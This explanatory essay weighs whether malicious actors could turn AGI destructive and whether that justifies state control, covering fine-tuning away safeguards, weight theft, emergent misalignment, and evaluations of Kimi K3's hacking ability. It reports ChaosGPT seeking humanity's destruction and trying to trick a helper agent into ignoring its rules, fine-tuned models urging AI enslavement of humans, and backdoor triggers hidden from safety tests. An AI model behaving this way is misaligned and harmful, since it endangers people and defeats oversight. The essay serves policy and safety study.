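# Whether a malicious actor could make an AGI destructive despite its creator's restrictions, and whether that justifies coercive public control of powerful AI

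## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) limit what their systems will do. A commercial chatbot will normally refuse to help design a bomb, and the company may close the account of a customer who keeps asking. These limits do not necessarily bind an AI that someone else builds, copies or alters. A common argument in AI policy is therefore that a malicious actor (a person, group or state that wants an AI to cause serious harm) will eventually control a very capable AI that has no working restrictions. Proponents add that private companies cannot prevent this, and conclude that governments should control powerful AI by force of law.

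The argument combines a factual claim about what could happen with a moral claim about what governments may do. Even conclusive evidence for the factual claim would not settle the moral one.

### What counts as AGI

The argument is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. Definitions differ in how capable the system must be. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires AGI to match humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) plans for a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

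Whether AGI already exists depends partly on the definition. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. Neither named a test, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that no generally accepted test exists. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

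This dispute has limited bearing on the argument about malicious actors, because a system that met no definition of AGI could still be expert enough in one field, such as virology, to help someone kill a great many people.

### Weights, and who holds them

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In the first and most expensive stage of training, the developer runs huge quantities of text, images or sound through the model and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Fine-tuning is later training, on far less data and at far lower cost, that changes the behaviour of an existing model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Aguirre (2025), in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, reports that users stripped the safety training from Llama 2, which Meta had released, for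 about $200 in server fees.

For example, a school might give its pupils a homework assistant that the developer wants to explain algebra and comment on drafts, but not to write whole essays. If the assistant is a hosted model, pupils send their questions to servers that belong to the developer or a partner, and the weights stay on those servers. If it is an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them at home. A pupil's older brother can then fine-tune his copy on a few hundred finished essays until it stops refusing to write them. The developer will probably never hear of it, and could not undo it anyway, because taking the file off a website does not delete the copies people have already saved.

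In one intermediate arrangement, some developers keep the weights on their own servers but let customers fine-tune the model remotely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, observe that these customers are in a position close to that of the model's designers, although they never hold the weights.

### Where a restriction can sit

The developer of the homework assistant could put its ban on essay-writing in any of five places, or in all of them at once.

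| Place | In the homework assistant | Who can change it while the model is hosted | What someone with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer leaves collections of school essays out of the data | The developer, by training again | Supply the missing material and train on it |
| Trained behaviour | The model learns to decline requests for whole essays | The developer, or a customer with fine-tuning access | Fine-tune the refusals away |
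| Filters | A separate program blocks answers that look like complete essays | Whoever runs the server | Run the model without the filter |
| Account monitoring | Staff notice a pupil who requests an essay one paragraph at a time, and suspend the account | Whoever runs the service | Use the model with no account at all |
| Contract | The school's agreement forbids ghost-writing | The parties, or a state that overrides them | Break the licence and risk a lawsuit |

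Filters and monitoring can work well, but only while the model runs on the developer's server. Trained refusals are copied along with the weights, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a tiny amount of further fine-tuning can overwrite them. Gaps in the training data last longest because nobody can reactivate a skill the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples before training can prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. However, the model may also lose useful abilities, and training datasets are so large that they are hard to clean.

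### Four ways to end up with an unrestricted AI

A developer may never add restrictions, either out of indifference or because they want the AI to be harmful. A malicious actor then has no restrictions to defeat, and other companies' precautions do not make that AI any safer. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a milder version of this problem, in which several research groups could each release a risky system and the least cautious group decides the outcome for all.

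Someone other than the developer may obtain the weights of a model built with restrictions, through an open release, a leak or a theft. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat such a person as effectively a designer, able to retrain the system at will. Theft would be the worst of these routes, since developers generally keep the weights of the most capable models private. Bengio and colleagues report no publicly confirmed case of theft as of December 2025, but add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

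A customer of a hosted model has fewer ways to misuse it than someone with a copy of the weights. The customer can look for a jailbreak, which is a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Jailbreaks are plentiful, and one public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. But because the company still holds the weights, it can monitor what the customer does, fix the weakness and close the account. It can't do any of this to someone running their own copy.

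Finally, a state may order a developer to remove the restrictions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that malevolent governments could coerce a model's designers. This case differs from the other three because the company's own staff would do the work, with full access. Safeguards that a company uses against outsiders offer little protection against the company itself.

### Misuse and misalignment

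Writers on AI safety distinguish harm that a person intends from harm that originates in the AI itself. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing an AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes, and misalignment as the AI knowingly causing harm that the developer did not intend. Both definitions assume that the developer does not want the harm, so neither covers a developer who does. It is more useful here to define misuse as any harm that a person, including the developer, intends and an AI helps to cause.

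Much technical safety research aims at alignment, which in its narrow sense means getting an AI to try to do what its designers or users want. Success would remove the danger of an AGI working against those people's wishes, but the AGI would still pursue bad goals if the people directing it had them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment may even make misuse easier, because a would-be dictator could not carry out a long plan with an AGI that does not follow instructions. They note that the inventors of constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback from another model, acknowledged that the method also makes harmful systems easier to train.

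There are two serious replies. The first is to align the AGI with everybody. If it gives weight to the interests of every being that matters morally, there are no outsiders whose interests it ignores, and the worry seems to disappear. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this as a point about the concept of alignment, but answer that in practice whoever can retrain the system can use the same techniques to narrow whose interests it serves. The second reply is that a sufficiently capable AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, because it would be cleverer than the people trying to misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take this seriously too, but worry that training may instil the goal only in part, that customers will not want an assistant that resists them, and that many safety researchers want AI to stay open to outside correction, which would also let the wrong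 person redirect it.

The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reaches a bleaker conclusion by supposing that many people each control an obedient AGI that can improve itself. Whoever attacks first would probably win, and the people readiest to attack are likely to be the worst of them. One commenter objected that a well-meaning group could use the same advantage to move first and stop further AGIs from appearing. The reply was that scrupulous people would hesitate longer. The argument depends on a guess that attack will beat defence, and the post itself gives nuclear deterrence as a counterexample, which has held so far, though with only nine participants.

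None of this is a case against alignment research, even though alignment determines only whether an AI follows somebody's aims, not whose. *Position* (2026), which warns that alignment methods can serve censors, still opposes halting the research, partly because models without safeguards would help criminals and terrorists.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the case for government control looks like this:

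1. Some AI will be capable of causing mass harm.
2. Restrictions on an AI are choices of whoever controls it.
3. Some of the people who gain control of such an AI will be malicious.
4. Private precautions cannot stop all of them.
5. Coercive public control would reduce the danger at an acceptable cost.
6. Therefore, coercive public control of powerful AI is justified.

Coercive public control means control by a state or group of states, backed by penalties or force. It includes licensing, under which nobody may build or release a model without official permission, and nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or control of a company.

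The first premise is close to true by definition if the AI is an AGI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reason that groups of very capable people can make biological weapons, so a system at least as capable as those people also has the knowledge to do so. But they grant that for systems short of AGI, the need for equipment and hands-on skill may still hold most people back. How much harm an AI makes possible therefore also depends on its user's equipment and skill.

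The second premise holds for AI that works anything like today's because, as Aguirre points out, the training process that puts guardrails into a model can also remove them. Gaps in the training data are a partial exception, as would be an AGI that truly resisted misuse. Neither is yet reliable enough to weaken the premise much.

For the third premise, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people, hoping to bring about the end of the world. People with such aims are rare, but the number of people who hold a system matters as much as their average character. Suppose each holder independently has a one in a thousand chance of being both malicious and competent. The chance that at least one of *n* holders is both is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for ten holders and 63% for a thousand. The one in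 a thousand is invented, and nobody knows the real figure, but even a very small chance per holder makes it likely that at least one is both if enough people hold the system.

The fourth premise is the strongest claim of the set, mainly because of the word "all". According to Shah and colleagues, a careful developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, keep the most dangerous abilities for vetted customers, and limit the number of employees who can reach the weights on their own. These measures hinder hostile customers and thieves, but they have no effect on a rival company that skips them or on a model whose weights are already public.

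If all four premises are true, a malicious actor could come to control a destructive AI despite anything its original creator did. This conclusion is worth knowing but modest, because it includes no date or probability. It also doesn't establish that an attack would succeed, since defenders will have AI too. Shah and colleagues, for instance, propose using AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers find them. Nothing in the argument concerns governments, so someone could accept all of it and conclude that the world should spend heavily on vaccines and computer security.

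The fifth premise is the first to involve governments. It claims that coercion would work and that its downsides would be bearable, and these claims are in tension. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that containing a dangerous model after training would mean restricting the hardware that could run it, which is much harder than restricting training. A government that waits has to supervise far more computers and people, but acting early means restraining companies based on a forecast.

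Coercive control also creates a risk of the kind of misuse it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour restricting access to the most dangerous systems, warn that governments could overreact to terrorism by keeping AI in a few trusted hands, and that the result could be a totalitarian regime that AI makes very hard to dislodge. A state that controls powerful AI can also order its restrictions removed. Whether control is justified therefore depends on how the misuse it prevents compares with the misuse it makes possible, and the answer may well differ from one measure to the next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many social measures, including independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and identity checks on customers, would probably lower the risks of both misuse and misalignment. A law imposing any of these would also be coercive, but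 an argument that supports identity checks may not support nationalisation.

Even with the fifth premise, the conclusion does not follow. Showing that a policy would reduce the danger at an acceptable cost does not show that a government may force it on people, including people who have harmed nobody and never intend to. Aguirre's essay shows how easily a reader can miss this gap. It argues that guardrails would not survive the release of an AGI, and concludes that developing AGI should be a collective decision. In between, it compares AGI to nuclear reactors and synthetic organisms, which no society would let private firms develop and release without oversight. The comparison is reasonable, but it supports the conclusion only for a reader who already believes that a danger of that size gives the public a right to interfere.

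The missing premise would have to be roughly that a state may use force against people who have done nothing wrong when this prevents a far greater harm and no milder measure would do nearly as well. Many people accept a rule of this sort for quarantine. People who believe the state may restrain only those who have done or threatened wrong will reject the premise. They can accept all five of the other premises and still deny that anyone may shut down a careful laboratory because of what a stranger might do with its work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case for accepting such a rule when the harm is the ruin of civilisation.

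## AI built to be destructive

Bostrom's argument concerns dangers that developers cannot remove by being careful. The plainest example is an AI that someone builds to do harm. Until about 2015, writers on AI safety paid little attention to this possibility because most of them were thinking of a well-meaning programmer who makes a mistake.

### Eight paths to a dangerous AI

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the usual science-fiction scenario, in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels, as probably the least likely way for an AI to become dangerous. It sorts the other ways by cause and timing. The cause may be somebody's intention, a mistake, the AI's surroundings, or changes the AI makes to itself, and each can operate before or after deployment, which gives eight paths.

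| What made the AI dangerous | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody's intention | (a) A military builds a robot soldier, or an employee sabotages a safe project | (b) A hacker reverses the goal of a medical AI, so that it causes cancer instead of curing it |
| A mistake | (c) A design error leaves the AI indifferent to human safety | (d) The AI misreads a command, or a user gives a badly thought-out one |
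| Surroundings | (e) Researchers run an AI of unknown origin, such as one hidden in an alien radio signal | (f) A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the AI friendly |
| The AI itself | (g) An AI that rewrites itself to become cleverer loses its built-in rules | (h) An AI passes every test for years and then turns on people |

A few of these are far-fetched, but *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of published AI risks, used the grid as the starting point for its own classification of causes. Path (b) also covers ordinary misuse, such as using a chatbot to generate fake news for political gain.

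Yampolskiy ranks deliberate design as the most dangerous path and the hardest to defend against, because someone who designs an AI to do harm can also give it every other defect, including those that could arise by accident. He adds that sceptics tend to dismiss AI risk as a side effect of particular designs, one that may never appear in the finished system. That objection does not apply when the designer intends the harm.

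This reasoning is sound about the worst case but doesn't establish how often it will occur. The Conversation's *Fighting malevolent AI*, Yampolskiy's summary of his work for general readers, calls deliberate harm much more likely than a spontaneous rebellion but offers no figures. The argument also overlooks that many of these defects would hinder the builder. A cult that wants everyone dead may not care whether its AI stays under control, but someone who wants to rule a country cares very much and has to solve much the same alignment problem as an honest developer.

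Yampolskiy thought little could stop paths (a) and (b) once AI was widespread. Some writers had hoped for a benevolent "singleton", a single AI dominant enough to prevent anyone from building a hostile one, but a hostile singleton might well come first. He also expected little progress until creating malevolent AI was a crime, but he recognized that such a law would be hard to write because legislators would have to distinguish a malevolent AI from a slightly more effective weapon. People also disagree about what is malevolent. An AI that the Islamic State built to enforce its religious law would look malevolent in the West even if it worked exactly as intended, and the Islamic State would see an AI that enforced liberal democracy the same way. A government that bans malevolent AI therefore also decides what counts as malevolent, and it probably won't apply the ban to its own military first.

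### Who might build one, and what would help them

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers only AI that is made malevolent on purpose. Although its subtitle offers instructions for creating such an AI, Pistono and Yampolskiy left out any non-obvious detail that an attacker could use. They defended the topic by comparison with computer security, where they argued that protections improve because researchers publish attacks as well as protections. AI safety had hundreds of papers on safe machines but, as far as they knew, none on hostile ones.

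Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven kinds of people and groups that might build a destructive AI. They include militaries, governments, corporations, would-be world rulers, hackers, doomsday cults, suicidal people, psychopaths who want a place in history, and criminals who want to blame a machine for their crimes. The last two are people who ignore precautions because they deny that AI is dangerous, and unethical safety researchers who need a problem to justify their funding. The deniers are careless rather than malicious, and hardly any of the others want to kill everybody. Pistono and Yampolskiy accept this, but reply that a wish to subjugate one group, or to gain an advantage over somebody, would be enough motive.

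They think two conditions would help such a builder, the first being a lack of oversight. They propose a board of experts to identify research projects that might lead to AGI. They think the board is very unlikely to stop AGI but might slow its development, so a malicious group would benefit if the board were never created. They expect obstruction to be easy. Deliberately spreading public doubt could delay agreement, as it has on climate change, and even if the major powers signed a treaty, one small state outside it might be enough to undermine it.

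A board that reviews research proposals catches only the people who submit them. To find a group that is hiding, the board would need inspectors or some way of knowing who is running very large numbers of computers, and it would then look much more like a police force than a review panel.

The other condition is secrecy. Pistono and Yampolskiy argue that closed software and hardware would let a malicious group work unobserved, behind trade secrets, patents or national security. They call closed software unethical and appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. But they acknowledge that publishing the code of a safe AI would let people who could never have written it turn it into a harmful one, and they say they do not know how to prevent this.

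Their doubt now looks stronger than their argument. Openness works in cryptography because reviewers can look for flaws while the key stays secret, but a developer who publishes a model's weights keeps nothing secret. Reviewers also cannot read a model's goals from billions of numbers as they can read a program.

### Would a very intelligent AI refuse?

A malicious builder might still fail if an AI clever enough to destroy a civilisation were also clever enough to see that it should not. Pistono and Yampolskiy reject this hope by citing the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. According to the thesis, an agent could have nearly any combination of intelligence level and final goal.

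By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which is as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as for curing malaria. He allows some exceptions to the thesis, since a very dim agent could not hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay clever for long. More importantly, he notes in a footnote that the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible but not necessarily easy to build. The thesis therefore removes one reason to expect a malicious builder to fail at giving an AGI the goal they want, but it doesn't show that they would succeed.

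The main objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truth and act on it. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* answers two versions of this objection. One, drawn from Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, is that an AI that reasons better than people about everything would also reason better about morality, and could reconsider its goals. Peter Railton adds that moral learning and other learning seem to depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths among other evidence. Dung grants that such an AI might write excellent papers on ethics. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no reason to act on those papers, because giving up the goal would mean fewer paperclips.

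But people do seem to revise their deepest goals. Dung replies that they do not revise their drive to eat or breathe, and that humans and machines may differ here. His answer works better against Müller and Cannon than against Railton. If learning to notice what matters morally also involves coming to care about it, a builder might be unable to train an intelligent AI without also giving it a conscience.

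The other version, from Olle Häggström, combines three claims: there are objective moral truths, an AI could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Philosophers call the last claim internalism. Together they seem to imply that a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any human) would be motivated to act morally. None of them is a fringe view. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths and 41% towards internalism, although he notes that people who believe in objective moral truths are less likely to accept internalism.

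Dung answers that internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If an AI said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it had not really made that judgement, but this would not have prevented the deaths. Bostrom had made the related point that an agent could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts fully.

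*Against Coercion* (2026) restates the hopeful view that if moral values are objective and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow those values whatever its designers want. Terrorists would then struggle to use such an AI, but the argument depends mostly on the AI being a moral agent. A person who wants a weapon has no reason to build a moral agent, and could discard any version that disobeyed.

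Current training methods give some reason to think that a malicious builder could make an AGI destructive. In reinforcement learning, developers choose what to reward and the system learns to get more of it. Dung cites game-playing systems that learned to move in circles indefinitely because it scored points, even though it looked pointless to a human player. He leaves open whether an AGI's broad competence could come from training on an arbitrary reward. If it could not, builders might be unable to give an AGI some destructive goals, but nobody has shown this.

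### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, a user gave an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity. The agent, ChaosGPT, was a version of Auto-GPT, a new program that let a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out with tools such as web search. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that its goals also included establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, and that the user left it to run without a stopping point.

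ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device from 1961. It produced a plan to attract followers interested in such weapons and started a second agent to help with the research. When that agent replied that it was focused on peace, ChaosGPT generated instructions meant to trick it into ignoring its programming. This didn't work, so ChaosGPT went back to searching. By the time Vice reported on it, its efforts had produced two tweets on an account with 19 followers.

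The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributed ChaosGPT's failure to a lack of intelligence and means. Agents of this kind planned badly over long stretches and repeated their own mistakes, and ChaosGPT had access to nothing more dangerous than a search engine and a social media account.

The episode is weak evidence about the models of 2026. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Current agents can work through the kind of long technical jobs it failed at, but even a better planner would need laboratories, money or access to other people's computers, which ChaosGPT lacked. The user also seems to have been making a video, and a serious attacker would be unlikely to post the attempt on YouTube. The helper agent's behavior is more relevant to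 current models, because it ran on GPT-3.5 too. The same model refused the project in one role and carried on with it in the other, so its trained restrictions evidently depended on how it received the task.

### How far narrow harmful training spreads

ChaosGPT's user asked for destruction outright. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues show that a model can also become generally hostile after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. They first reported the effect in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment.

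Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes and no warning about them. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But its answers to questions unrelated to programming also included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and plainly harmful advice. Another model graded its answers to a set of selected questions and rated 20% of them misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. When the researchers fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 instead, the rate was about 50%.

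The controls help to explain this effect. Training on secure code did not produce it, so practice at programming was not the cause. Training on the same insecure code did not produce it either when the user in each example had asked for that code, say for a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns the apparent intention behind the answers. A programmer who hides a flaw in a customer's code is probably malicious, but one who supplies a flaw on request is probably a teacher.

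Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The second group complied with such requests but did not become hostile elsewhere, while the insecure-code models still refused most of them. A terrorist would want the compliant model, not one that turns hostile unpredictably and still usually refuses to help build a bomb. Hostile models could be more useful for sabotage, because the team could also train them to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. A safety test that never used the word would miss the problem.

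Later work suggests that the effect is real but varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both among the largest. They also note that the original 20% came from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. This is a better estimate of how often such a model would misbehave on ordinary questions, though it is still high for a product with millions of users.

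Schreiber and Goldstein found that the hostility usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, they could avoid it by stopping early and still keep at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues, who had tracked a single mid-sized model through training, doubted that such a simple remedy would work. The disagreement matters to companies that fine-tune models for honest purposes, but early stopping would not prevent somebody from making a model hostile on purpose, because they could keep training.

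Malicious data may not be necessary to cause misalignment. *Position* reports misaligned answers at rates of 5.9% after training on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, neither of which contained anything harmful. Harmless training does not usually cause misalignment, however. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause it. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. The researchers scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and found that two models with the same overall rate could be misaligned in quite different ways.

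*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments also induced misalignment, and a handful of good examples at first seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but most of that effect depended on the lengths of the answers in the training data. With the lengths evened out, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned. A result that depends on something so superficial is weak evidence that a model's character has lastingly changed, for better or worse.

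Misalignment can also pass from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate lists of numbers, removed numbers with sinister associations such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could also become misaligned. A developer who screens training data for harmful content would see nothing wrong with those lists.

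These experiments show that a small amount of narrow training can undo good behaviour well outside the subject of that training, at least in some large models and in a minority of answers. They do not show that anyone has produced an AI with a steady destructive purpose. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. The results also do not settle Railton's question about intelligence and conscience, because the usual method discards incoherent answers before counting, and Domingues and colleagues warn that it can fail to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

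### Could only a few groups build one?

A natural objection is that the people most likely to want a destructive AGI could not afford to build one. Doomsday cults lack both the money and the rare expertise needed to build a leading model, and most organisations that have both would not want to destroy the world.

The forum post *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* argues the opposite. It supposes a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so quickly that whoever uses it first can take over the world. A malicious takeover would then succeed if someone wanted to attempt it, could obtain the AGI's code, and managed to use it before anyone stopped them. The post gives each of these conditions a probability of one half, for a combined probability of one in eight.

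The estimates of one half only express ignorance. If each were one in ten, the combined probability would be one in a thousand. Commenters especially disputed the first two estimates. One pointed out that mass shooters almost never have an abstract wish to maximise suffering, and typically act in a personal crisis with a gun within reach. The post's author conceded the point about shooters, but answered that it would be hard to rule out a single exception among eight billion people. Another commenter estimated that he had a one in twenty million chance of getting hold of an AGI by befriending a famous technology executive and then betraying him. He thought the real danger came from a few very capable people who were close to the technology, or could take it by bribery or force.

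That seems right about who could get hold of an AGI early on. But the reply about cost applies only to building an AGI, and a malicious actor could use one that someone else built. Anyone can copy an open-weight model and retrain it cheaply, so the reply fails for these models as soon as a sufficiently dangerous one appears.

Theft is a weaker objection to the reply, because closely guarded weights are hard to steal, though a thief needs to succeed only once. The forum post notes that an attacker could also apply for a job at the company, and that malicious people who behave decently at work are hard to spot. A large budget does not protect a company from its own staff, and Yampolskiy's list of possible saboteurs included testers and even the janitor.

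Falling costs spread dangerous capabilities more slowly. The cost of training the most advanced model can rise every year while the cost of matching an older one falls, as hardware gets cheaper and methods become public. Suppose a model with a given dangerous ability costs $500 million to train, and that this cost halves every year. After nine years, it would be just under $1 million. A slower decline would only lengthen the wait. By then, the leading developers would have much stronger systems, which might help with defence, but the risk would still grow because far more groups could build the dangerous model.

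The reply holds for a while against poor and isolated attackers, provided that developers keep their weights secret. It does not hold against the militaries, governments and corporations at the top of Pistono and Yampolskiy's list, which could pay for an AGI today.

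## Kimi K3 and the limits of restrictions on downloadable models

Someone who could never afford to build a dangerous AI may be able to download one. Nobody has published the weights of a model that most researchers would call an AGI. But in July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was capable enough that the British and American governments tested how well it could attack computers. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, K3 was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard ahead of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot first offered K3 as a hosted model and published the weights soon afterwards.

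The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, stresses that publishing weights is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues note in the International AI Safety Report that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from hosted ones. K3 had few safeguards to begin with.

### What the government testers found

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 in the days before the weights were released. Their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is based on two tests, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could run.

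ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Early steps include reaching the faulty code and making it crash. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target by running any program on it. Because a model gets credit for partial progress, it can score fairly well without reaching the last step.

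The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must work through a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes compared K3 with the leading closed US models and with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the open-weight model that had been best at hacking until then. The exact ExploitBench percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

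| | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was a much weaker attacker than the best closed models. It completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 45%. But even a low rate is useful to someone who can keep trying. If the rate were one in ten and the attempts were independent, twenty attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. They would also be cheap, since AISI estimated that a run of this length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight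 model.

A real network would probably be harder to attack. The simulated one had no defenders or security software and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure that an attack could succeed. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and first gets it into the network, which is far short of mass harm.

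K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work. The institutes tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most each model could do. This is the right way to compare capability, but it does not reflect what a criminal can get. Anyone who downloads K3 gets everything the institutes measured, while someone who signs up for a leading American model gets it with the safeguards on. An attacker who cannot get past those safeguards may well find K3 more useful, even though it is less capable at hacking.

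The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so well on general tests and so poorly on this one. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain very little about hacking, and a model trained on them would have the same gap. If this is what happened, Anthropic's restrictions on its hosted model also limited the model of a rival that had never agreed to them.

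The evidence for this is thin. Moonshot denies distillation and attributes K3's gains to changes in its architecture. In *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), The Decoder reported that K3 was also far behind in mathematics, which no safety filter blocks. A simpler explanation is that K3 did well on popular tests but less well on hard problems in general.

### Leaving the knowledge out

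A developer could also create such a gap on purpose, by removing a subject from the training data instead of training the model to refuse questions about it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), after filtering out documents on topics that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models knew much less about those topics and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about biological threats. The models resisted this attack, and Bengio and colleagues report that filtering had a tenfold advantage over safeguards added later.

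*Deep Ignorance* also identifies a weakness in filtering. A filtered model lacks the dangerous facts but can still reason about them if they appear in its prompt, for instance through a search engine. Filtering therefore protects best against facts that are hard to find elsewhere. K3 and its successors also have several hundred times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, which could not test whether a much more capable model might work out some of what its developer left out.

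In October 2026 Moonshot applied the same idea to hacking. The Indian Express reports that for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming. When Moonshot tested how well the model could find and exploit software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering.

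Filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still succeeded about four times in five, so filtering would not hinder an attacker much. The filtered model also did better than K3 on Moonshot's test. Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed American models set that frontier, so a company could meet this aim and still publish the most capable hacking tool available for download.

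The difference between the two subjects probably explains much of the difference in results. Someone growing a dangerous virus needs specific facts, many of them obscure, and a model that wasn't trained on them will struggle to supply them. Breaking into a program mostly takes the skills of a good programmer, such as reading unfamiliar code and guessing where it will fail. Moonshot deliberately kept those skills in the model because customers want them.

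Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November. The most informative test would be for outsiders to train the model on the missing material and measure how quickly the skill came back, as O'Brien and colleagues did with theirs. No such outside test seems to have appeared by early December. Without one, the 81.0% measures what the model can do as released, which is the minimum an attacker would have to work with.

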